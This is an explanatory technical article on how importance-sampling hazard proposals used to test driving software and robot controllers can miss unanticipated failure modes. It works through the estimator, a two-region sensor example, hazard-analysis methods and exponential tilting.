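# How parametric hazard proposals miss unanticipated failure modes

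## Sampling rare hazards for training: the basic method

A hazard proposal is a probability distribution from which a simulator draws dangerous conditions (a sensor error, a gust, another driver's sudden braking) more often than they occur in reality. Engineers use hazard proposals to train and test agents, such as driving software, robot controllers and autopilots, whose failures are too rare to turn up in ordinary simulation. The method is based on importance sampling, a standard statistical technique that draws from a distorted distribution and then weights each draw to undo the distortion. Engineers often pick the distorted distribution from a parametric family, a set of distributions indexed by a few numbers, as normal distributions are by their mean and variance. This reduces the computation needed, but it requires the engineer to guess where the failures lie, and a failure that nobody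 anticipated may lie elsewhere.

### Why ordinary simulation wastes its runs

The obvious way to learn how often an agent fails is to run it many times under realistic conditions and count. Statisticians call this plain, or crude, Monte Carlo. If the agent fails with probability $\ell$ and the engineer makes $N$ independent runs, the fraction of failures is right on average, and its relative error (its standard deviation as a share of $\ell$) is

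$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\ell}{N\ell}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N\ell}}.$$

The expected number of failures in $N$ runs is $N\ell$, so precision depends almost entirely on how many failures occur. Estimating a probability of one in a million with a relative error of 1% takes $10^{10}$ runs (Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, 2013, *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*).

Even less extreme failure rates require many simulation runs. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) starts from a walking controller for Go2, a four-legged robot, with a failure rate of $3.58 \times 10^{-4}$ on simulated terrain. At that rate, one failure takes about 2,800 runs on average. Estimating the rate with a relative error of 10% takes 100 failures, or about 280,000 runs. The shortage of failures also affects training, because nearly all of those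 runs show the controller doing what it can already do. The shortage gets worse as the controller improves. After the paper's method had reduced the failure rate to $1.47 \times 10^{-4}$, each failure took about 6,800 runs.

Testing an agent can take more episodes than training it. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand, using 300,000 episodes, after which it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Another 300,000 episodes of plain Monte Carlo testing would produce fewer than three falls on average. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that plain Monte Carlo found no failures in a commercial self-driving truck system, while two samplers that learn where to search found some.

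### The weighted estimate

The hazard variables are the quantities that the simulator draws at random and that the engineer can control. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) includes a test problem in which an F-16 fighter dives towards the ground and an automatic system has to pull it out. The hazard variables there are the aircraft's initial roll and pitch and the drift of its roll and pitch sensors at each moment, 202 numbers in all. We write $x$ for one complete setting of the hazard variables.

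The base distribution, $p(x)$, is the distribution of the hazard variables that the engineer assumes for deployment. According to an introduction to black-box safety validation from Stanford, it comes from expert knowledge or real-world data, so it is a model and can be wrong. The failure set, $F$, contains every $x$ at which the agent fails. It may consist of several disconnected pieces, called failure regions. A failure mode is a distinct way of failing. For example, the F-16 can hit the ground or stall. A mode often corresponds to one region, but it doesn't have to.

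With $\mathbb{1}_F(x)$ equal to 1 when $x$ is in $F$ and 0 otherwise, the failure probability is

$$\ell = \int \mathbb{1}_F(x)\,p(x)\,dx.$$

Now let the simulator draw from a different distribution $q(x)$, the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the integral changes nothing, provided $q$ is not zero where it matters:

$$\ell = \int \mathbb{1}_F(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx.$$

The right-hand side is an average over draws from $q$, so the engineer can estimate it with $N$ such draws:

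$$\hat\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}_F(x_i)\,w(x_i), \qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The ratio $w$ is the importance weight. If the proposal makes a hazard fifty times as likely as the base distribution does, each failure that hazard causes gets a weight of 1/50.

A good proposal greatly reduces the number of draws needed for an accurate estimate. Kroese and colleagues estimated the probability that a project made up of ten activities of random length would run past a distant deadline. A million weighted draws gave $1.72 \times 10^{-6}$ with an estimated relative error of 2%, while a million plain draws typically gave about $3 \times 10^{-6}$ with an error of 60%.

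The derivation still holds if any other quantity replaces the indicator, including the gradient that a learning algorithm uses to adjust the agent, so the method can be used for training. He and colleagues choose scenarios by predicted risk and then resample their training batches in proportion to $p/q$. This restores the realistic frequencies only roughly, because they normalise the weights within a finite store of selected scenarios. Resampling also cannot produce a scenario that never entered the store.

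### The ideal proposal

One proposal is better than all others for estimating $\ell$. It is the base distribution restricted to the failures and rescaled so that it sums to one:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{\mathbb{1}_F(x)\,p(x)}{\ell}.$$

Every draw from $q^*$ is a failure and every weight equals $\ell$ exactly, so a single draw would give the answer with no error.

The main obstacle to sampling from $q^*$ is the indicator in its formula. Writing the indicator down requires knowing the failure set, but the simulator shows only whether one particular $x$ fails, after the run. The formula also contains $\ell$, the number the engineer is trying to find, which is the reason usually given for calling $q^*$ unavailable. This is a smaller obstacle because Markov chain methods, which explore the space of hazards by accepting or rejecting small moves, can sample from a density without knowing its scaling constant.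 Kroese and colleagues use them on $q^*$ for this reason. A Markov chain still has to find each failure region, however, and Kruse and colleagues caution that it may need many iterations to find all the modes. Methods that learn an approximation to $q^*$ from data also need many examples of failure, as *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) observes.

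The formula changes slightly when the hazard variables do not fully determine the outcome. In the setting of Uesato and colleagues, the tester chooses the starting condition $x$ but cannot control other randomness in the agent and its environment, so the same $x$ leads to failure on some runs and not on others. If $f(x)$ is the probability of failure from $x$, the best proposal is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. This reduces to $q^*$ when $f$ is always 0 or 1.

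A small invented example, with figures calculated from the normal distribution, makes this easy to check. The example has one hazard variable, $X$, with a standard normal base distribution, and the agent fails when $X$ is at least 3 or at most −3.2. For instance, $X$ could be the standardised error of a car's distance sensor. When $X$ is 3 or more, the car overestimates the gap and hits the vehicle in front. When $X$ is −3.2 or less, the car brakes hard unnecessarily and another driver hits it from behind.

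| Failure region | Probability under the base distribution | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Right: $X \ge 3$ | 0.00135 | 66% |
| Left: $X \le -3.2$ | 0.000687 | 34% |
| Both | 0.00204 | 100% |

Plain Monte Carlo produces a failure about once in 491 runs and needs about 49,000 runs for a 10% error. The ideal proposal puts all its probability above 3 and below −3.2, with none in between, so no single normal distribution can match it.

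### Three ways to miss a failure

A proposal can miss a failure because of what the engineer let vary, the parametric family, or the search within that family. Distinguishing these causes is useful because fixing one may not fix the others.

Sometimes the hazard variables don't include the cause of a failure. The F-16 simulation starts every dive at 950 feet. If some failure occurred only from another starting altitude, no choice of $q$ over roll, pitch and sensor drift could produce it. Likewise, if the car in the example also crashed on ice but the simulator contained only dry road, the estimate would settle at 0.00204, the correct failure probability for dry road, however many simulations the engineer ran.

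In other cases the proposal includes the right variable, but its family is too narrow. No member gives the region useful probability, or none does so without neglecting another region. In the example, exponential tilting (reweighting the base density by an exponential factor) yields the family of normal distributions with variance 1. A mean near 3 covers the right region and a mean near −3.2 covers the left, but no mean covers both. Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, say that restrictive families tend to struggle with multiple failure modes. They list as an advantage of their own method that it needs no prior knowledge of the modes' number, location or geometry. An engineer would want to know all three before choosing a simple family, but knows none of them for an unanticipated failure.

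A parametric family can also contain a good proposal that the search never reaches, because fitting procedures use only the runs already made. The cross-entropy method, for instance, repeatedly refits the family to the worst samples so far, so a region that contributed none of those samples does not affect the fit. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) reports that existing methods degenerate on several test problems with more than one mode.

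A wider parametric family can still miss failure modes. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a language model produces a specified rare output. They build the proposal by altering the model's own weights, which makes the family very flexible. Because the event almost never occurs in early samples, they guide the search with a stand-in score. If the score is low for some of the outputs that make up the event, training can move probability away from those outputs and make them even harder to find. The penalty they add to keep the proposal from concentrating too much cannot recover them.

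Uesato and colleagues guide their search with failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. In the median case, this method found a fall of the humanoid in about 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing. The method relies on the final agent failing in ways related to those of its predecessors, and they say it is insufficient if the new failures look nothing like the old ones.

### Unbiased on average, wrong in most runs

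If $q(x)$ is positive wherever $p(x)$ is positive, then $\hat\ell$ is unbiased, meaning that its average over endless repetitions of the whole experiment equals $\ell$. (Strictly, $q$ has to be positive only at those failures that can occur under $p$, but nobody knows in advance where those are.) Every normal distribution is positive on the entire line, so any normal proposal satisfies the condition in the example, even one that sits far to the right. A narrow family or a lost search therefore does not make a failure impossible to sample, but it causes trouble at practical sample sizes. An omitted cause is different because the guarantee of unbiasedness concerns only the distribution of the variables that the simulator draws.

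Suppose a proposal sends half its draws to the right region, in the same relative proportions as the base distribution, and one draw in a million to the left region, with the rest spread over harmless values. The engineer makes 10,000 draws. In 99 experiments out of 100, no draw lands on the left. The estimate is then near 0.00135, about a third too low, yet the relative error estimated from the spread of the observed weights is only about 1%. In the remaining experiment, a draw lands on the left with an average weight of 687, and the estimate rises to about 0.07, which is 34 times too high. The average over all the experiments is 0.00204, the true value, as the theory predicts.

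Yang and colleagues give a formula that shows where the error comes from. Let $r$ be the probability that a draw from the proposal is a failure. The squared relative error is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right],$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the proposal's mix of failures departs from the base distribution's mix, and is zero when the two agree. The proposal just described has $r$ of about one half, so the first term is only 1. The second is about 114,000. The true relative error at 10,000 draws is about 340%, against 22% for plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs. A high proportion of failures among the draws is thus weak evidence that a proposal is any good.

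The engineer also cannot detect the problem from the weights, because the large ones belong to hazards that the proposal hardly ever draws, and a typical batch does not contain them. In a toy calculation by Yang and colleagues, where the proposal concentrates on one side of the event, most batches missed the other side and so severely underestimated $\chi^2$. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* that when simulations are limited, it is hard to say how far to trust an estimate that is unbiased in theory. Their guarantee for finite samples relies on drawing a fixed share of hazards from the base distribution, which caps every weight.

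The lopsided proposal harms training more directly than it harms estimation. Over 10,000 training episodes, an agent encounters the right-hand failure about 5,000 times and very likely never encounters the left-hand one. The same number of episodes in ordinary simulation would have included the left-hand failure about seven times.

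## Deciding which hazards the generator can produce

Before choosing a proposal, an engineer has to decide what the simulator will vary, how often each value occurs in reality, what counts as a failure and, usually, how to score a run that did not fail. These decisions limit every proposal, however flexible. They also depend heavily on what the engineer already knows, because at this stage there may be no failures to learn from.

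### Causes that the simulator holds constant

Let $c$ stand for the conditions that the simulator keeps fixed, such as the road surface, and let $c_0$ be the value it uses. If $\ell(c)$ is the failure probability under condition $c$, the failure probability in deployment is

$$\ell_{\text{true}} = \sum_c P(c)\,\ell(c),$$

but the simulator can only estimate $\ell(c_0)$. A proposal moves probability around among the values of $x$ and leaves $c$ at $c_0$. Every other condition therefore has probability zero, whether the proposal is a single normal distribution or a large neural network.

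In the running example, suppose that one trip in a hundred is on ice and that the car crashes on a fifth of those trips. The true failure probability is then 0.0040, about twice the dry-road figure. Icy crashes make up half of all failures, as many as the two sensor failures combined. Checking the proposal against plain simulation would not reveal the error, since both use the same simulator. But if the engineer adds road surface to the hazard variables, plain Monte Carlo produces an icy crash about once in 500 runs.

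Engineers often fix conditions on purpose to keep a study manageable. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) starts from 143 recorded crashes between passenger cars. It keeps the most common type, the rear-end crash, and then the most common value of each environmental factor, which gives clear weather and daylight. No search within these conditions can find a failure that occurs only in rain or darkness. Choosing the most common value of each factor can also exclude most crashes, even when each value alone covers a majority. If 70% of crashes happened in clear weather and 70% in daylight, and the two were independent, only 49% would have happened in both.

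Sometimes engineers exclude a hazard because it falls outside the question they want to answer. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) gives a language model real crash records as examples and has it write new scenarios. The prompt forbids scenarios in which another vehicle rear-ends the tested car, because the aim is to test whether the tested car brakes at a safe distance. That rule would remove the left-hand failure in the running example, the crash from behind.

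A missing variable can also lie outside the vehicle. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights there. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This procedure had worked in smaller outages, but this time so many robotaxis requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

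A simulator that tests one car at a time has no variable for the number of other cars waiting for an answer from remote staff. Waymo does not say what its simulations varied, so the incident illustrates the problem but does not prove that Waymo had it. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. His description fits the example, because an engineer who simulates only the driving software leaves out the remote staff it relies on.

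Adding the number of waiting cars would not be enough if the base distribution treated the cars as independent. If 100 independent cars each need help 1% of the time, the probability that 20 or more need it at once is about $2.5 \times 10^{-20}$. If a power cut is in progress 0.1% of the time and gives each car a 50% chance of needing help, the probability is about one in a thousand. If the base distribution assumed independence, a proposal could still draw such moments often, but the weights would shrink their contribution to the estimate to almost nothing. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others during the outage, and that this is hard to resolve with an approach that treats each vehicle as independent.

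### What counts as a failure, and as nearly one

The definition of failure can hide a hazard that the simulator does produce. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang et al., 2026) alters traffic scenes to create dangerous encounters and then runs driving software in them. A run fails if the software causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. This is a fair way to judge the software because it excludes crashes that were someone else's fault. But if fault is always assigned to the driver behind, the left-hand failure in the running example is not counted. A robotaxi that stands still at a dark junction would not count as a failure either.

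Many methods also need a score function, which measures how close a run came to failing, to guide the search toward failures. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025), in *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, studied a driver model's response when another car cuts in. They ranked the runs by their smallest time to collision, the time the two cars would take to hit each other if they kept their current speeds, and built the proposal from the most critical runs. They warn that this measure may not suit other types of scenario. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025), a literature review, also lists time to collision among the traditional metrics that fail to capture real-world complexity.

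A score function works only if near misses exist and moving from one to a worse one should eventually lead into the failure region. In the running example, the gap to the vehicle in front works as a score on the right, where it shrinks as the sensor error grows. On the left, the car brakes too early and the gap in front widens, so the runs closest to a rear-end crash get the safest scores. Using the smaller of the gaps in front and behind would fix this, but only an engineer who had already thought of the danger from behind would choose it.

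### A fault with no near misses

Some failures have no near misses for any score to measure. Suppose a driving system has 20 on/off settings, such as headlights, wipers and trailer mode, and a software fault disables the brakes for exactly one of the $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations. The car drives equally well in all the others, so every run that doesn't fail has the same score.

Some searches refit the proposal each round to the highest-scoring tenth of their samples. When all the samples have the same score, such a search keeps a random tenth, so the new proposal differs from the old one only by chance. Over many rounds these differences can accumulate until one setting is always on or always off, and the search may then be unable to generate the fault.

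Each run without a failure rules out one combination and gives no information about the rest. After 100,000 different combinations, the probability of having found the fault is 100,000 / 1,048,576, or 9.5%. The probability is the same for every search method, parametric or not, if the engineer has no idea which combination causes the failure.

Now suppose that the car brakes a little worse for each setting that matches the faulty combination, and that the score measures this. The search can start anywhere, flip one setting at a time and keep each flip that raises the score, and it will reach the fault in at most 21 runs. The failure is exactly as rare as before, but the search finds it quickly because near misses now raise the score.

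The number of settings the fault depends on also matters. If the brakes fail whenever three particular settings have the wrong values, regardless of the other 17, one random run in eight reveals the fault. If the fault depends on ten settings, finding it takes about a thousand runs. So random testing can work well without a score if the fault depends on only a few settings.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, describes a robot that made dangerous windmilling movements when it received "infinity" as a joint angle. Infinity is a special code in computer arithmetic, so trying larger and larger ordinary angles may never reach it, and a normal distribution over angles gives it probability zero. The testing method he describes mixes exceptional values with normal ones, according to the type of data each message carries. Testers need to know how computers represent numbers, but not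 where the fault is.

### Compiling the list

One systematic way to identify hazards is HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a method from the chemical industry that combines each quantity in a design with guide words such as "more", "less", "no" and "late". For the distance reading in the running example, "more" leads to the right-hand failure and "less" to the left-hand one. "No" suggests a missing reading and "late" an outdated one, and the single variable $X$ can represent neither. Ten minutes of HAZOP would have pointed to both failure regions and to these two gaps in the simulator.

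In STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, analysts examine commands instead of quantities. They ask what happens if each command is missing, comes when it shouldn't, comes too early or too late, stops too soon, or lasts too long. For the remote confirmation of a dark traffic signal, "too late" is an obvious entry. The analysts then have to work out what could delay the confirmation, and the method does not guarantee that they will think of a city-wide power cut.

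The car industry's standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. It attributes them to insufficiencies in the specification or in the system's performance. For example, a camera may work as designed but be unable to see through low sun. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), the usual procedure is to define the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to operate, identify triggering conditions that could affect its performance, and derive test scenarios from them.

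The standard also has a category for what this procedure misses, unknown unsafe scenarios (area 3), alongside known safe (area 1) and known unsafe ones (area 2). According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard requires manufacturers to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable, and to keep monitoring vehicles in the field. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and William Widen object to the general approach of safety standards, saying that current terminology emphasises specifically identified hazards, while a vehicle without a human driver has to cope with an open world. Area 3 partly answers this objection, since it requires an argument about hazards that nobody has identified, but it does not provide a way to generate them.

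*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes an automated search for area 3 scenarios, in which a program places objects on a grid and flags each layout that makes a navigation system violate its safety limits. The search discovers layouts that nobody knew were dangerous. But the program can only produce layouts that its grid can express, so it can find unknown values of the variables in the grid but not a variable that the grid leaves out.

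A hazard list based on one standard also omits whatever that standard excludes. According to the Swedish edition of ISO 21448, SIS's *Vägfordon — Säkerhet i den avsedda funktionaliteten*, the standard covers remote assistance that can affect safety but excludes cyberattacks and the faults covered by ISO 26262. An engineer who took hazard variables only from an ISO 21448 analysis could therefore build a simulator that never produces component failures.

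Recordings of real driving can add hazards that no analyst proposed. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to sort German highway recordings into as many as 253 categories. They then calculated how many scenarios a data set needs for 95% confidence that it contains every category above a given frequency. For a frequency of one in 100,000, the result was about 300,000 scenarios. This is consistent with the probability of missing a category of frequency $p$ in $N$ independent scenarios, $(1-p)^N$, which falls to 5% when $N$ is about $3/p$.

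Their figures are approximate, because they ran far fewer simulations than their accuracy target required. They also balanced the data so that lane changes and lane keeping were about equally frequent, so the category frequencies don't match those of a real highway. A greater limitation for finding missing variables is that each scenario contained only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles over three seconds. Two scenarios that differ only in rain or in a blinded camera look identical in such data. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) notes more generally that a database can have high coverage even if its scenarios leave out relevant aspects.

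### The heavy-tail argument

How much an engineer gains by extending the list depends on how many kinds of hazard there are. Koopman has argued since 2018 that there may be too many. In the talk, he starts with a self-driving car that is supposed to have one critical mishap per 100 million miles. Confirming this takes roughly a billion test miles, about 25 round trips on every road in the world. He then imagines a car that meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles and compares two possible explanations for that rate.

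| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Average distance between surprises of any kind | 1 million miles | 1 million miles |
| Kinds seen in 1 billion test miles | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Average distance between surprises after fixing every kind seen | Much longer; with luck, none are left | 1.01 million miles |

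In both cases the test produces about 1,000 surprises, and the engineers fix every problem they see. This makes the car safe if there are 100 kinds of surprise, but only 1% better if there are 100,000, because almost every later surprise is then of a new kind. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare cases together make up a large share of the probability, as they do here.

The argument applies even more strongly to simulation than to road testing. A billion miles on the road includes some hazards that nobody listed, whereas simulation, as Koopman puts it on another slide, only tests things you have thought of. A good proposal can reduce the billion miles to a few thousand runs, but only for hazards already on the list.

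So many kinds are plausible because, as Koopman points out in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an edge case can be a new combination of ordinary things. For example, a pedestrian may rest a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, and a construction worker may hold a stop sign on a movable pole. The car should drive on after the pedestrian has crossed, but it should wait for the worker to turn the sign round. Person, pole and sign are all common in training data. A set of 1,000 ordinary features contains about 166 million different groups of three.

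It is uncertain whether real surprises follow this pattern. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" in the talk. His later essay is more confident, but its main evidence is the industry's reliance on remote assistants, not a measured distribution. The calculation also assumes that fixing one kind of surprise does nothing for the others, yet a car that learned to slow down whenever it was unsure what it was seeing might handle thousands of kinds. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), his summary of the original paper, Koopman agrees that generalising from observed cases to classes of unusual situations will help. He concludes that cars also need to recognise when they are facing a surprise, since finding and fixing individual failures may never be enough.

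### Fitting the base distribution to recorded driving

Other researchers are more optimistic about recorded data, at least for the hazards it contains. They argue for fitting scenario distributions to recordings because ordinary driving is plentiful, and its variation may show how often extreme versions of the same behaviour occur. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation* (O'Kelly et al., 2018) took this approach early on. It estimated the probability of an accident under a base distribution of standard traffic behaviour, using adaptive importance sampling to do so 2 to 20 times faster than plain Monte Carlo.

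*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reported that a formula with one or two parameters fits both human and automated driving, with an average $R^2$ of about 0.97. The formula fits both common behaviour and rare, dangerous deviations much better than models based on the normal distribution. If this holds up, engineers can estimate the frequency of behaviour that rarely appears in their recordings.

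The shape of the sensor error's tails strongly affects the failure probability. In the running example, suppose the error has the same mean and variance as before but follows a Student $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. The total failure probability rises from 0.0020 to 0.0127, and the left-hand region's share of failures grows from 34% to 46%. An engineer who wrongly assumed a normal distribution would still get 0.0020 from any correctly weighted proposal, because the weights reproduce whatever base distribution the engineer supplies.

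Real data do not always show which shape is right. De Gelder and colleagues extracted 2,916 cut-ins from German highway recordings and described each by the speeds of the two cars, the sideways speed of the one changing lanes, and the distance between them. They fitted the data with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each data point, and with normalizing flows, neural networks that reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one. Kernel density estimation gave an estimated collision probability about 40 times higher than the flows did. The flows fitted the data better overall but no better at the extremes, where the collisions happen, and they did worse with less than about half of the data. The true probability was unknown, so De Gelder and colleagues could not tell which estimate was closer.

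This research concerns a different tail from Koopman's, so it does not refute him. A fitted distribution extrapolates from moderate to extreme values of a recorded quantity, such as how abruptly other drivers cut in. Koopman's tail consists of different kinds of events, many of which the data has no variable for. For example, even a perfect fit to the four cut-in numbers would not show how often a worker holds up a stop sign.

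### How many real crashes a catalogue covers

Companies have no agreed way to decide when their list is long enough. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine testing experts at nine companies in six countries, and none reported an established method for telling when scenario coverage is sufficient. The sample is small and most interviewees were recruited through the researchers' own contacts, but they came from both large manufacturers and small firms.

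One can at least compare a catalogue with crash statistics. Zeng and colleagues did this with the 37 pre-crash types that the US road safety agency, NHTSA, uses to classify crashes.

| Requirement | Types that meet it | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Involves another road user, so that the method applies | 23 | 71.3% |
| Public driving data contain the necessary road users and maps | 16 | 57.8% |
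| The method produced at least one valid scenario | 11 | 46.9% |

The method therefore missed crash types that account for 53% of crashes. About four-fifths of that share was ruled out before the method generated anything. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes with animals or objects were outside its scope, and other types required information missing from the data, such as traffic-light states or examples of reversing cars. A better search could recover at most the remaining fifth. The 46.9% coverage figure is also generous, since Zeng and colleagues count a whole crash type as covered after one valid scenario.

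*TRACE* (2026) uses official reports to reconstruct individual crashes, including the actual road layout, in a driving simulator. It began with 100 randomly chosen reports, and its coverage analysis includes the 52 crashes it reproduced. If the crashes that dropped out were the more complicated ones, the benchmark is easier than a random sample of real crashes would be.

Crash statistics are also a limited benchmark for automated driving because people were driving in nearly all the crashes behind NHTSA's categories. A catalogue could cover all 37 types and still omit a hazard such as a fleet of robotaxis waiting for remote confirmation.

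## Exponential tilting and the failure regions it rarely samples

After fixing the hazard variables and their base distribution, the engineer has to choose a family of proposals. Exponential tilting, one of the oldest, makes hazards in one chosen direction more likely. It is extremely efficient when all the failures lie in that direction, but if some lie elsewhere, it can be much worse than ordinary simulation while appearing to work well.

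### What tilting does to a distribution

The engineer picks a statistic $T(x)$, which turns a setting of the hazard variables into a number, and a strength $\theta$. The tilted density is

$$q_\theta(x) = p(x)\,\exp\big(\theta T(x) - \kappa(\theta)\big), \qquad \kappa(\theta) = \log \int p(x)\,e^{\theta T(x)}\,dx.$$

The log normaliser, $\kappa(\theta)$, makes the density integrate to one. Its slope, $\kappa'(\theta)$, is the average of $T$ under the tilted distribution, so the engineer can choose that average and solve for $\theta$. Of all distributions with that average, the tilted one is closest to the base distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

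For a standard normal variable and $T(x) = x$, completing the square shows the effect:

$$e^{-x^2/2}\,e^{\theta x} = e^{\theta^2/2}\,e^{-(x-\theta)^2/2}.$$

The result is again a normal distribution with variance 1, but its mean is $\theta$. Other common distributions also stay in the same family when tilted. The examples below all use $T(x) = x$ and $\theta = 3$.

| Base distribution | After tilting by $\theta$ | Example with $\theta = 3$ |
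|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ | Normal, mean $\mu + \theta\sigma^2$, variance $\sigma^2$ | A standardised sensor error goes from mean 0 to mean 3 |
| Poisson, rate $\lambda$ | Poisson, rate $\lambda e^{\theta}$ | Cut-ins go from 0.1 to 2.0 per trip |
| Bernoulli (yes or no) | The odds of "yes" grow by a factor $e^{\theta}$ | A sensor dropout goes from 0.1% to 2.0% of trips |

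Choosing $T$ involves guessing which values are dangerous. With $T(x) = x$, a positive $\theta$ makes large values more likely and very negative ones less likely, and no $\theta$ makes both more likely. Using $T(x) = x^2$ would change the variance instead. With several hazard variables, $\theta$ has one component for each, and tilting a normal distribution moves its mean to a point the engineer chooses.

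### Aiming at the most likely failure

The usual method is to set the proposal's mean at the failure with the highest base density. For standard normal variables, this is the point of the failure set nearest the origin, which structural engineers call the design point. The method comes from large deviations theory, the mathematics of how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink. When an event is very rare, almost all of its probability lies close to its most likely point, so a proposal centred there resembles the ideal one.

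The weights show why this works. For any tilt, they are

$$w(x) = \exp\big(\kappa(\theta) - \theta T(x)\big),$$

which becomes $e^{4.5 - 3x}$ for the tilt of a standard normal to mean 3. If the agent fails only when $X \ge 3$, half of the draws are failures, and none has a weight above $e^{-4.5}$, or 0.011. No single draw can upset the estimate. The table compares the runs needed for a relative error of 1% at two thresholds, with the tilt placed at the threshold each time (figures calculated from the normal distribution).

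| The agent fails when | Failure probability | Runs, plain Monte Carlo | Runs, tilted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X \ge 3$ | $1.35 \times 10^{-3}$ | 7.4 million | 34,000 |
| $X \ge 6$ | $9.9 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{13}$ | 69,000 |

When the failure becomes more than a million times rarer, the tilted sampler needs only twice as many runs. Statisticians call a method asymptotically efficient if the number of runs it needs grows more slowly than any positive power of $1/\ell$ as the failure probability $\ell$ goes to zero.

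A method that is efficient in this sense can still need more runs as failures become rarer. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) proved in *Beyond exponential tilting* that the relative error of a single tilted draw grows like $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$ as the noise strength $\varepsilon$ shrinks. In one of their test problems, which has 4,000 random inputs, the failure probability falls from $1.2 \times 10^{-3}$ at $\varepsilon = 1$ to $5.0 \times 10^{-203}$ at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. At the proven rate, that takes about ten times as many runs, a very small increase for such a large drop in probability. They also remove the growth in error by using the curvature of the failure boundary near the most likely point. This makes the estimate for a known failure region more precise but does not help find other regions.

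The exact position of the tilt matters little if an engineer knows roughly where the failures are. *Efficient Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulation with Applications* (2013) shows that the tilt with the smallest variance has its mean inside the failure region, not on its edge. For $X \ge 3$ the best mean is about 3.16, but moving the mean there from 3 reduces the variance by less than 2%. Even a mean of 2, which *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) would call under-tilting, only about doubles the variance.

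Finding the most likely failure point is harder. With many variables it is an optimisation problem, and the guarantees of Li and colleagues require gradients, a smooth failure boundary and a single dominant point. A driving simulator that reports only "crash" or "no crash" provides no gradients, and the engineer does not know whether there is a second point.

### One tilt in the running example

In the running example, the agent fails when $X \ge 3$ and also when $X \le -3.2$. The most likely failure is at 3, so the recipe gives the proposal $N(3,1)$. A draw from this proposal lands in the left region with probability $2.8 \times 10^{-10}$, or about once in 3.5 billion runs. Ordinary simulation reaches that region about once in 1,455 runs.

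| | As seen in a typical batch of 10,000 runs | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 0.00135 | 0.00204 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 0.000025 | 0.58 |
| Variance compared with plain Monte Carlo | About 330 times smaller | About 1.7 million times larger |

This is the same problem as with the lopsided proposal in the first section, but more extreme. The true probability lies 28 standard errors above the estimate, and only one batch in about 354,000 contains a left-hand failure. A single such failure has a weight of at least 1.3 million and raises the estimated probability above 100, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

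The enormous true variance has a simple source. The variance depends on the average squared weight over the failures, which is

$$\int_F \frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)}\,dx = e^{9}\,P\big(N(-3,1) \in F\big).$$

Tilting towards 3 therefore makes the variance depend on how much of the failure set lies near −3, its mirror image. The right region contributes $8.0 \times 10^{-6}$ to this integral. The left region begins at −3.2, very close to the peak of the mirror-image distribution, and contributes about 3,400.

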